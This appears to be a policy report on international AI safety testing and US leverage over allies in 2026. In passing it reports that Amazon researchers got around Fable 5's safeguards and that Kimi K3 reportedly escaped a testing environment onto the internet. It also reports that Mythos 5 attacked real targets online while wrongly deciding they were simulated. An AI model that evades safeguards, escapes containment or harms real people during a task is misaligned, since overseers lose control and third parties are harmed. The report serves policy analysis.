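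The administration also made CAISI's work harder to see. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI* cautioned that the testing had not necessarily stopped. In June officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they carried out Trump's order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

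Some objections came from Trump's own party. Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI publish again (letter reproduced in Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports had warned businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. In August Khanna complained that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which the Action Plan had asked it to study.

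CAISI has also been renamed, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Since September, Trump has been campaigning to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, describes the homeland security secretary correcting a reporter who said "AI" during a briefing on a nationwide grounding of flights. The new vocabulary applies across the government, so the centre's new name is little evidence of its purpose, and the older abbreviation is clearer.

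A change in who supervises the staff could matter more. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported in October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, to report to its science and cybersecurity chiefs. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, said that CAISI still had no permanent director and that its officials had been asked to report informally to the White House. Some critics feared political staff would alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring CAISI more attention and money.

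CAISI needs more money. It receives $10 million a year, and the Associated Press puts the British institute's budget at about eight times that. Transformer puts it at nearly six times CAISI's, because it also counts CAISI's share of a government technology loan, and reports that the British institute has more than three times the staff. A bill in Congress would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, still far below the British figure.

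CAISI also has limited influence over decisions. When Washington blocked foreign access to Anthropic's newest models in June, CAISI had apparently tested one of them days earlier, but Transformer found little sign that the results affected the decision. The "Gold Eagle" clearinghouse for finding software vulnerabilities and managing access to some advanced models did not list CAISI as a participating agency, according to The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*. Still, Reuters reported in October that CAISI had a role in the framework for testing models before release. CAISI has kept its expertise and access to developers but has lost much of its public voice.

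### How the network works

The network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China and India are not members. The network has no legal powers over companies or its own members. In practice, it develops testing methods that several governments can use.

In a joint test, the institutes first choose a model and a set of tasks. They then agree on settings such as how many attempts the model gets and who or what grades its answers. They run the tasks, sometimes with each institute testing in its own language, and look for reasons when their results differ. A difference may come from the model, or from a bad translation or one team giving the model more time.

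The network's early exercises mainly used open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Members did not have to ask a developer for access, and every institute could check the others' work. But governments most need to know about closed models that a company has not yet released. To test those, an institute depends on its own voluntary agreement with the developer and usually owes the company confidentiality.

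| Exercise | Institutes | Models | Tasks | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Led by the United States, Britain and Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Academic knowledge; inventing claims absent from a supplied text; several languages | A trial of methods for later tests |
| Languages, February 2025 | Nine members, without the United States | Two open-weight models | More than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to defeat safeguards | Safeguards varied by language and type of harm; automated graders and people did not always agree |
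| Agents, 2025 | Nine members, without the United States | Open and closed models | Leaking sensitive information, fraud and hacking | Mostly lessons about how to test agents |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | The United States and Britain only | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 | Writing attack code; attacking a simulated company network | Behind the best American models, but able to complete a full attack occasionally |

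The second exercise covered ten languages, including English, French, Kiswahili, Telugu, Farsi and Cantonese. Attackers can easily switch languages, so safeguards that work only in English offer weak protection. The exercise also exposed a problem with using one AI model to grade another's answers, as institutes often do. A grader that works well in English may misjudge answers in languages it handles less well. The network learned less about frontier risk, because the prompts mostly concerned ordinary crime and privacy and the models were not the most capable available.

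The American and British institutes had already worked together in late 2024, when they tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. NIST still lists this testing among CAISI's past work. Both institutes had access to the companies, and the network's other eight members did not take part.

### The Kimi K3 test

The joint test of Kimi K3 is the best example of what two governments can do together under the Trump administration. Moonshot released the model as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, after which nobody could withdraw it. UK AISI and CAISI published their findings on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

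They first gave the model 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, and asked it to turn each into a working attack. Models earn credit for intermediate steps, such as crashing the software. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model for hacking in June. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choice on the target, which is the most serious result. The most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

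The other test was an attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest models had done so in six and seven of ten. The simulated network had no defenders and a planted route to the goal, so the result applies to small, poorly protected companies rather than to banks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the tests.

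The evaluation was preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run, and Kimi K3's overall score was based on a single benchmark. To compare ability fairly, the testers also needed the American developers' cooperation to switch off the safeguards on their closed models. Chinese developers have no comparable arrangement with the two institutes.

The test was useful because, within a week of the model's release, two governments had warned companies that a freely available model would soon be able to attack weak networks by itself. But the institutes had no prospect of persuading Moonshot to delay publication or strengthen the safeguards. According to Khanna, Kimi K3 escaped from a testing environment in August and reached the open internet.

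The publication also came a month after officials ordered CAISI to pause publishing, so the reported pause was incomplete. The administration may have been willing to release findings about a Chinese model that was weaker than its American rivals, or the British institute's involvement may have made it awkward to withhold them.

### From San Francisco to Seoul

The United States founded the network. According to NIST, then commerce secretary Gina Raimondo announced it at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The Commerce and State Departments hosted its first meeting in San Francisco that November, two weeks after Trump won the presidential election, so the members knew from that first meeting that American support might not last.

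The clearest documented sign of American withdrawal came soon afterwards, in the network's reports on its second and third joint exercises. They list participants from every member except the United States and give no reason for its absence. The American institute was then losing senior staff and did not know whether it would survive, so it may have been absent without having decided to boycott the network. Singapore and Britain led the exercises instead.

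By the end of 2025 the United States was participating again, on different terms. CAISI hosted the members in San Diego in early December, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. At the meeting, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. It emphasises public trust and wider use of AI, and does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

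The network's old name had become inaccurate. Britain and the United States had both removed "safety" from their own institutes' names, and the French body is an institute for evaluation and security, though Canada and Singapore still have safety institutes. The members probably chose the new name partly to make the network acceptable in Washington, but no public document shows that the United States demanded the change or made a trade threat over it.

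In February 2026 the network published a list of agreed practices and open questions on automated evaluations, which are tests that a computer can run and score without a person checking every answer. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) described the preliminary consensus as reflecting many of CAISI's own efforts, including its draft guide to automated benchmarks. According to the document, CAISI takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence, and will continue to advocate for American interests. The administration evidently preferred to claim the network rather than disown it, since the document also credited CAISI with founding the network in 2024, seven months before the institute took that name.

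The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside another research conference, and completed their first best-practice guide. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guide, which is for outside evaluators and covers how to choose a benchmark that suits the purpose of a test, keep results comparable, get the best performance out of a model, and record and debug a run. The guide builds on a NIST document, so American methods have become part of the common standard.

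These details can change a test's conclusion. In the simulated network attack, each model could process up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. With a much lower limit, Kimi K3 might never have finished, and a government might have concluded that the model could not carry out a full attack. Two governments that test the same model with different limits may therefore get different results.

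Three members wrote about harder questions for the Seoul meeting. Singapore's institute examined how to test a whole AI system in realistic conditions rather than the model alone. France's institute advised evaluators with little time or computing power to start by asking what decision a test would inform. Canada's institute argued for being as open as possible about a test's purpose and method, while withholding dangerous data and successful ways of defeating safeguards. Canada's position is hard to reconcile with a pause on nearly all of CAISI's reports.

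### Whether the network has lost its purpose

Some real changes support the view that the new name hides a loss of purpose. The network began as a group of safety bodies, and its public language is now about measurement, trust and adoption. Its main publications of 2026 concern how to test models, while the most important published test of a dangerous ability that year came from two members working without the rest of the network. Evaluation can become an end in itself if nobody is willing to say what result would be unacceptable.

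The opposing view is that changing the network's name was a small concession to keep the United States involved. Without the United States, the network would have little hope of seeing the leading American models before release. In return for the change, CAISI stayed in the network, hosted a meeting and contributed a draft guide. A method for testing whether a model can break into a company's computer systems works equally well whether the people running it call it safety or security.

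The network's record mostly supports the second view. It produced an agreed list of practices and a full guide within about seven months of dropping "safety" from its name, and the United States participated more after the change than it had for much of 2025. Trade disputes did not stop the work. Britain became coordinator in the same month that Washington suspended the two countries' technology deal, and British and American testers published their joint report on Kimi K3 four weeks after Trump threatened 100 percent tariffs over digital services taxes.

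Technical staff have their own reasons to continue joint testing, which trade officials do not share. Britain's institute is larger than CAISI and seems to be finding more vulnerabilities. Transformer notes that the safety documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI, though CAISI may have reported its findings privately. The United States would lose useful knowledge if it stopped working with Britain.

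The network has never set a limit on model capabilities, and it has no procedure for objecting to a release. Its members do not share all their pre-release results, partly because companies supply models under confidential agreements and partly for national security reasons. Kerry (2026), a former acting US commerce secretary, recalls in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* that foreign diplomats were frustrated that a pre-release review of Mythos was at first open only to American participants. He urges Washington to conduct safety reviews through the network, including reviews of the most advanced models.

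Kerry's proposal would move the network from shared methods to shared access, the third rung of the ladder of cooperation. Members would need secure ways to handle unreleased models, and developers would have to trust ten governments instead of one or two. CAISI's duty to oppose foreign regulation would make this harder. An American company might fear that the EU would use a shared finding to fine it, and that duty would give CAISI a formal reason to take the company's side.

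A binding agreement would need the network's methods, since governments cannot enforce a common limit if they measure models differently. They would also need to know the limit, but the threshold the United States now uses to identify its most dangerous models is classified, so other governments cannot adopt it or check whether a model has crossed it.

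## Access to American models and chips as leverage

A safety institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer provides access, and in 2026 the US government began to influence which foreigners American developers could give access to. This gave Washington a second kind of leverage over other countries, in addition to tariffs. An export control stops Americans from supplying something another country wants, such as an advanced chip or the use of an AI model, unless the US government grants a licence.

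An export control can take effect much faster than a Section 301 tariff. It is also harder on American companies, because they lose the revenue from the sales it blocks. It affects safety more directly too, since British officials, for example, cannot find out what a dangerous model can do if its developer is barred from giving them access. A tariff on British steel would not prevent them from studying the model.

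Trump's August 2025 threat to limit chip exports to countries with digital regulations was trade coercion. The 2026 restrictions on AI models came with no known demand on a foreign government, but they showed allies how quickly Washington could cut off their access.

### Controls on chips

Washington restricted allies' access to chips before it restricted their access to models. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three groups and limited how many advanced chips most of them could buy. *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (Calcara, 2026) notes that Greece, Portugal, Poland and the three Baltic states faced stricter licensing than other EU members, despite strongly supporting American security policy. EU leaders worried that the rule would split their single market.

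The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, saying it had stifled American innovation. But in November Trump said Nvidia's most advanced chips would go only to American firms, and in December he said China could buy the H200, which is nearly as advanced, if the US government received a 25 percent fee. Calcara identifies three competing purposes in these decisions: denying technology to rivals, keeping American industry ahead, and having something to trade in negotiations. An ally that does not know which purpose a restriction serves cannot tell what would get it lifted. European governments have meanwhile promised to buy large volumes of American AI chips, partly to avoid higher tariffs and export controls.

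### From Project Glasswing to the June order

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it kept the model from the public and offered early access through Project Glasswing, a group of companies and agencies that could use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. Glasswing at first admitted only American participants. Separately, the British institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, according to Newstimes (2026).

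Anthropic announced wider access to the model on 2 June and offered it to the EU after weeks of negotiations. On 9 June it released two versions of a newer model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems that block requests for dangerous help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it.

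Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, because American export law treats sharing controlled technology with them as an export. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Newstimes (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening.

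The legal basis was new. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department had never treated an AI model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give the department authority over such remote access. Lutnick also relied on a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners from every country. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

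### The security reasons and Anthropic's objection

The administration feared that foreign military intelligence services might obtain the models' hacking abilities. Lutnick's letter gave no specific reason for acting on 12 June, but Anthropic later said that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

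Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, called this a narrow problem that did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic said that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop new frontier releases. When it repeated the tests, several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All the models Anthropic tried could also produce the one demonstration of an attack.

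Anthropic has a commercial interest in this account, but the government published no evidence against it. Anthropic also reported that CAISI researchers had tested the safeguards and agreed they were extremely strong. The government's concern is more convincing for Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model. But the Amazon report concerned Fable 5, and Washington let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again before it released Fable 5.

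Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models. It wanted Congress to set out a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and it thought the order met none of those conditions.

The administration's quarrel with Anthropic may have contributed to the order. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a label it had never before given an American firm. But in late June the administration also asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to approved partners at first. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking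 the customers".

### How Washington lifted the controls

On 26 June Lutnick allowed listed American organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. In a letter that day, quoted from a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, he said Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that he could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

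Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new safeguard that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refused harmless programming requests more often. It also promised American officials earlier access to models, staff to work with their testers, and computing power for government research. Anthropic made these substantial safety commitments only to the US government. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, while Glasswing's foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos 5.

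The US government kept some influence over access after that. In July CNBC reported that developers would need government approval for the lists of partners allowed to use their most capable hacking models. A White House official denied that the government approved releases and said companies took part voluntarily, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. After the June order, a developer might reasonably doubt that it could refuse to take part.

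### What foreign testers lost

Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes how the EU lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic had offered it. The British institute probably also lost access in June, for about two and a half weeks, because the order's wording covered its foreign staff and the partial release of 26 June named only American organisations. No public statement confirms this. The institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and it was testing Mythos 5 in July.

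The July tests are an example of what governments can learn from access to a model. Britain's AI Security Institute ran one hacking exercise 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, AI agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and a version of GPT-5.6 with some safeguards switched off took the other two.

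In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. These results are evidence about loss of control in an American model, a subject missing from CAISI's 2025 task list. The incident also gives Washington some reason for caution, since the institute's test setup let the agents reach real targets. But OpenAI and Anthropic had similar failures in their own testing.

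In September the British institute's access became much less reliable.

| Model and date in 2026 | What the British institute could do |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Test it and publish findings six days after its announcement |
| Fable 5, 9 June | Help to test its safeguards before release |
| GPT-6 Astra, around the start of September | Test it before public release |
| Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Nothing before launch |
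| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, 22 September | Wait, if the developers followed a White House request to hold the models back until US testing |

Anthropic did not explain why it withheld Mythos 5.1. The Financial Times reported that the company had given comparable American organisations access, and that British officials feared a protectionist trend among American developers. The Cabinet Office avoided criticising Anthropic. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that the institute still worked closely with the company, and said of AI risks that "no country can tackle them alone".

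The White House request later that month is better documented. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the developers were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that Washington wanted to ensure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners.

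A short delay could serve that purpose, because a stolen model is dangerous and testers often receive versions with weaker safeguards. But the argument is less convincing for a model that foreign customers will soon be able to buy. A delay would also make more sense if Washington had consulted Britain on a timetable that gave the British institute time to test the model before release.

By 11 October the administration had reversed its decision, so American developers could again give Britain early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, describes this as a softer stance on international safety work. The reversal counts against the prediction of Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, who had called any British AI strategy that relied on Britain's testing institute for more than two years "unserious". But access is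 still voluntary, and The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, as saying that an institute depending on voluntary access "has no teeth". He called for mandatory independent testing.

A law requiring developers to provide access to their models would help only partly. The EU's AI Office has this legal power, which Britain lacks. But if Washington imposed another export control, a developer might have to break American law to obey the European one.

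### What allied governments said and did

Allied governments mostly responded to the June order by warning about dependence. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice president for technological sovereignty, called the order "another wake-up call" for Europe. Some European lawmakers described Washington's power to shut off access as a "kill switch". Before the June G7 summit, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the episode as a warning against relying too heavily on American technology, according to The State of AI.

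At the summit in Evian, France, European leaders had a chance to press both Trump and Amodei. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, they did not discuss the order at their meeting with the AI companies, and nothing conclusive came of it. There was also talk of a "trusted partners" scheme that would give certain countries access to the most advanced models. Chatham House warned that this could worry countries outside the scheme, which would have weaker defences against the same attacks.

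The EU kept negotiating with Anthropic. In September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5, about three months after the model's release. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which the agency still could not access.

### The American coalition

Washington also uses access as an incentive. The July 2025 AI Action Plan aimed to "drive adoption of American AI systems, computing hardware, and standards throughout the world". The administration created a programme to export the "full AI technology stack", meaning chips, models and the other parts of a working AI system. Other countries would then depend on American technology, which the plan's supporters think is good for American security. At India's AI summit in February 2026, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios offered to help partners achieve "strategic autonomy". The June order undermined that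 offer, as Kerry argues, because customers will hesitate to build on a model they could lose overnight.

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to keep China from controlling parts of the AI supply chain. About two dozen countries have joined, including Japan, South Korea, Australia, Sweden and Greece. Members can share in investment projects, and Washington encourages them to coordinate export controls. The EU has not joined as a body. Calcara thinks Washington may have excluded it, perhaps because of its AI regulation, but most member states may have chosen to stay out. The Netherlands, home of the chip equipment maker ASML, hesitated to join an American initiative that sidelined the EU.

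The AI Opportunity Statement of June 2026 is looser still. Its 35 signatories agreed to a "common purpose" and a "shared vision" with the United States, which they can do without changing any policy. *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a draft State Department letter to all 35, which Reuters revealed on 14 August. In the draft, the department warned that they could not belong to both Pax Silica and China's rival AI framework, writing that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing." Kazakhstan, which has large reserves of minerals used in chips, had prompted the warning by joining both.

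There is no public confirmation that the State Department sent the letter. The copy Reuters saw was undated, and the department refused to comment. Even if it was only a draft, the letter is the clearest sign that Washington considered making countries choose between the two coalitions. It set out no publicly known penalty, so it may have been a diplomatic warning rather than a trade threat.

In November, the United States and nine other Pax Silica members signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They proposed closer coordination on sensitive technologies, critical infrastructure and supply chain security. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, reports that China's foreign ministry objected to "exclusive blocs" in AI. It also cites a CSIS report that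 many middle powers are joining every AI initiative on offer, which suggests that an American ultimatum would be unpopular.

Published accounts of Pax Silica, the Opportunity Statement and the San Francisco Declaration do not mention testing dangerous capabilities, reporting incidents or preventing loss of control. Security in these texts mainly means protecting supply chains from China. The coalition could still help with frontier safety later, since governments that already coordinate export controls on chips might find it easier to agree on controls for models. But a country that had to leave China's framework to stay in the American one would be less able to bring the United States and China together.

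### A safety measure or a reason to build at home

Restricting a dangerous model can be a safety measure because it gives defenders a head start over criminals. Anthropic's June commitments to test models, share information and report misuse also resemble duties in the EU's AI Act. Allies could adopt such controls together, as the EU and the United States did with export controls on Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Calcara thinks a grand transatlantic agreement on AI is out of reach for now, but recommends joint risk assessments and regular talks to avoid surprises.

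The June order was poorly suited to this purpose because it distinguished users by nationality rather than by the danger they posed. It allowed an American criminal to use Fable 5 lawfully but not a British hospital's security team. Chatham House also argues that restricting a model just before release does not slow development, and that excluding foreign institutes weakens the evidence and trust governments would need in a shared crisis.

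Any such control gains only limited time. Britain's AI Security Institute found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A few months are valuable if defenders use them to fix software, and allied companies need that time as much as American ones do.

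Some evidence suggests that sudden restrictions encourage allies to build their own models, but its timing makes the effect easy to exaggerate. Kerry counts about 46 countries putting public money into some 135 sovereign AI projects, which aim to reduce dependence on foreign technology, but gives no total for the spending. He published the count less than three weeks after the June order, so nearly all the projects must have begun for other reasons. RUSI points to a new European package on technological sovereignty and to plans by a British industry coalition, including BAE Systems, for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Both were probably under way before the order, though it gave their supporters a much better argument.

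Kerry's experience suggests the distrust could last. He was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks exposed American surveillance of foreigners' internet traffic. The Obama administration disclosed more about its surveillance and added safeguards, but the EU's highest court has since struck down two arrangements for sending personal data to the United States.

More sovereign AI projects may not lead to many more frontier developers. Latam-GPT in Latin America and SEA-LION in Southeast Asia, for example, are regional models rather than rivals to Mythos. Europe lags in most parts of the AI supply chain, and a new developer would probably still need American chips, which Washington can also withhold. If Britain's industrial coalition built a frontier model, a future agreement would have to cover one more developer, but that developer would be in a country that already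 supports international rules.

Countries that want independence sooner can use open Chinese models, which neither the US government nor anyone else can switch off. Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek's models in Africa and Latin America.

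## What governments have agreed since Paris

Governments kept negotiating joint texts about AI while Washington decided on its own who could use American models. The United States accepted more of these texts than its refusal to sign in Paris might have suggested. But none of the texts that governments agreed between the Paris summit and early December 2026 creates a legal duty on frontier risk, and most barely mention the subject. The Manchester Compact would address frontier risk directly, but so far it is only a proposal by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham.

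| Text or process | Who accepted it | Frontier risk | Legal force | US position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including China and Britain | General language about secure and trustworthy AI | None | Endorsed it |
| US-China dialogue, May 2026 | The two presidents | "Guardrails"; keeping models from non-state groups | None, only a promise to talk | Agreed to talks, but Trump later rejected calls to work with China on safety |
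| G7 leaders' declarations, June 2026 | G7 members | Leaders discussed sharing information about incidents | None | Took part |
| UN scientific panel and Geneva dialogue, July 2026 | Open to all 193 UN members | The panel described the risks but recommended nothing | None | Voted against the panel's membership; sent an adviser to Geneva |
| Agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | 29 countries, none of them Western | No known commitments | Probably binding on how the organisation runs | Stayed out |
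| G20 ministerial statement, September 2026 | Every G20 member, according to the US | None | None | Hosted the meeting and proposed the principles |
| Manchester Compact, proposed November 2026 | Nobody yet | Human control, incident reports, independent checks | Not specified | No known response |

### New Delhi and the G7

India hosted the fourth summit in the Bletchley series in New Delhi in February 2026. The United States and Britain, which had refused to sign in Paris, endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as did China. The declaration called for secure and trustworthy AI but was mostly about spreading the technology's benefits more widely. Its initiatives were voluntary, and it set no limit on model capabilities.

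The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration while still opposing international rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told the same summit that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI. The declaration was compatible with that position because it was unenforceable and concerned adoption. The endorsement suggests that the administration's objection in Paris was to that particular text, and that it will sign a joint statement on AI if the statement requires little of the United States.

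The G7, a group of seven large democracies, began its Hiroshima AI Process in 2023. Under it, developers voluntarily report how they manage the risks of advanced AI. In 2026 the group's digital ministers welcomed a revised version of the reporting framework. According to Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI*, France also planned talks with the OECD and members of the network on making AI risk assessment frameworks easier to compare. Governments need this because if two developers categorize risks differently, an official who reads both reports cannot tell which company is being more careful.

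The G7 leaders adopted nine declarations at Évian in June, none of which mentioned the Hiroshima process, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The clearest commitments on AI concerned children. They included adapting a chatbot's language to a child's age and acting together against AI-generated abuse material. Leaders also discussed supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. Incident sharing is on the third rung of the ladder of cooperation, but the discussion produced no published commitment.

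### The UN panel and the Geneva dialogue

The Paris declaration supported a UN scientific panel on AI and a dialogue between governments, and both began work in 2026. The panel has 40 members from all regions. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who also led the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. The General Assembly approved the members in February, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against.

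The panel's first report describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they regulate but may find it is too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. The report found that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the panel's evidence. That choice may help the panel keep the trust of governments that disagree with one another, but it also leaves those governments without proposals to act on.

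Governments discussed the report in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, in the first AI forum at which all 193 UN members had a seat. In the more than 1,500 written submissions that the organisers collected beforehand, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help with skills, computing power and institutions. Most other groups put safety first. The difference is understandable, since most countries have no frontier developer to regulate and are more worried about being left behind. It would be an obstacle to a frontier agreement even without American pressure.

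The United States took part, but its representative, White House adviser Katie Strickland, did not rank high enough to commit it to anything. She emphasised AI adoption and economic growth. The EU's representative asked for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

The dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027 but has no General Assembly mandate beyond that. Of the experts who discussed the summer's meetings with Tanner and colleagues, several thought Geneva had given poorer countries their first real chance to shape AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract. Chan and Alden, of the foreign policy think tank LSE IDEAS, warn that new UN mechanisms could prove hollow and that competing regimes led by the G7 and China could split technical standards.

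### China's proposed organisation

China has been trying to build its own institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and Xi Jinping promoted it later that year at an Asia-Pacific summit where the United States skipped the leaders' session. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the organization, which will probably be based there.

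The Chinese foreign ministry says the organisation and related efforts aim to create an open and non-discriminatory environment for developing AI, according to *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. An agreement that founds an international organisation normally creates some legal duties, such as paying contributions, but no published account describes a duty concerning frontier models. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought the launch was more about appearances than clear commitments. They noted that no Western countries and few African countries had joined.

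Still, the organisation could matter for frontier safety, because China belongs to it but not to the network of safety institutes. In a draft letter in August, the State Department treated it as a rival to Pax Silica, the American group. China replied that all countries have the right to choose their partners, according to Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026). Pax Silica had grown by then. Calcara described the EU as outside it, but Tanner and colleagues list the EU among ten partners that joined in June.

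### What the G20 ministers agreed

The United States held the G20 presidency in 2026 and used it to seek support for light regulation. Ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026), published as the meeting opened, cited a Reuters report that a White House official wanted members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Canada had signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reported that the administration was also divided over its own AI strategy.

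The ministers' statement, published by the G20 (2026), endorses three Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies. Two concern funding research and bringing new technology to market. The third, on regulation, favours applying existing rules for each sector "where appropriate" and "focusing any new regulation on novel technology considerations that existing frameworks cannot address".

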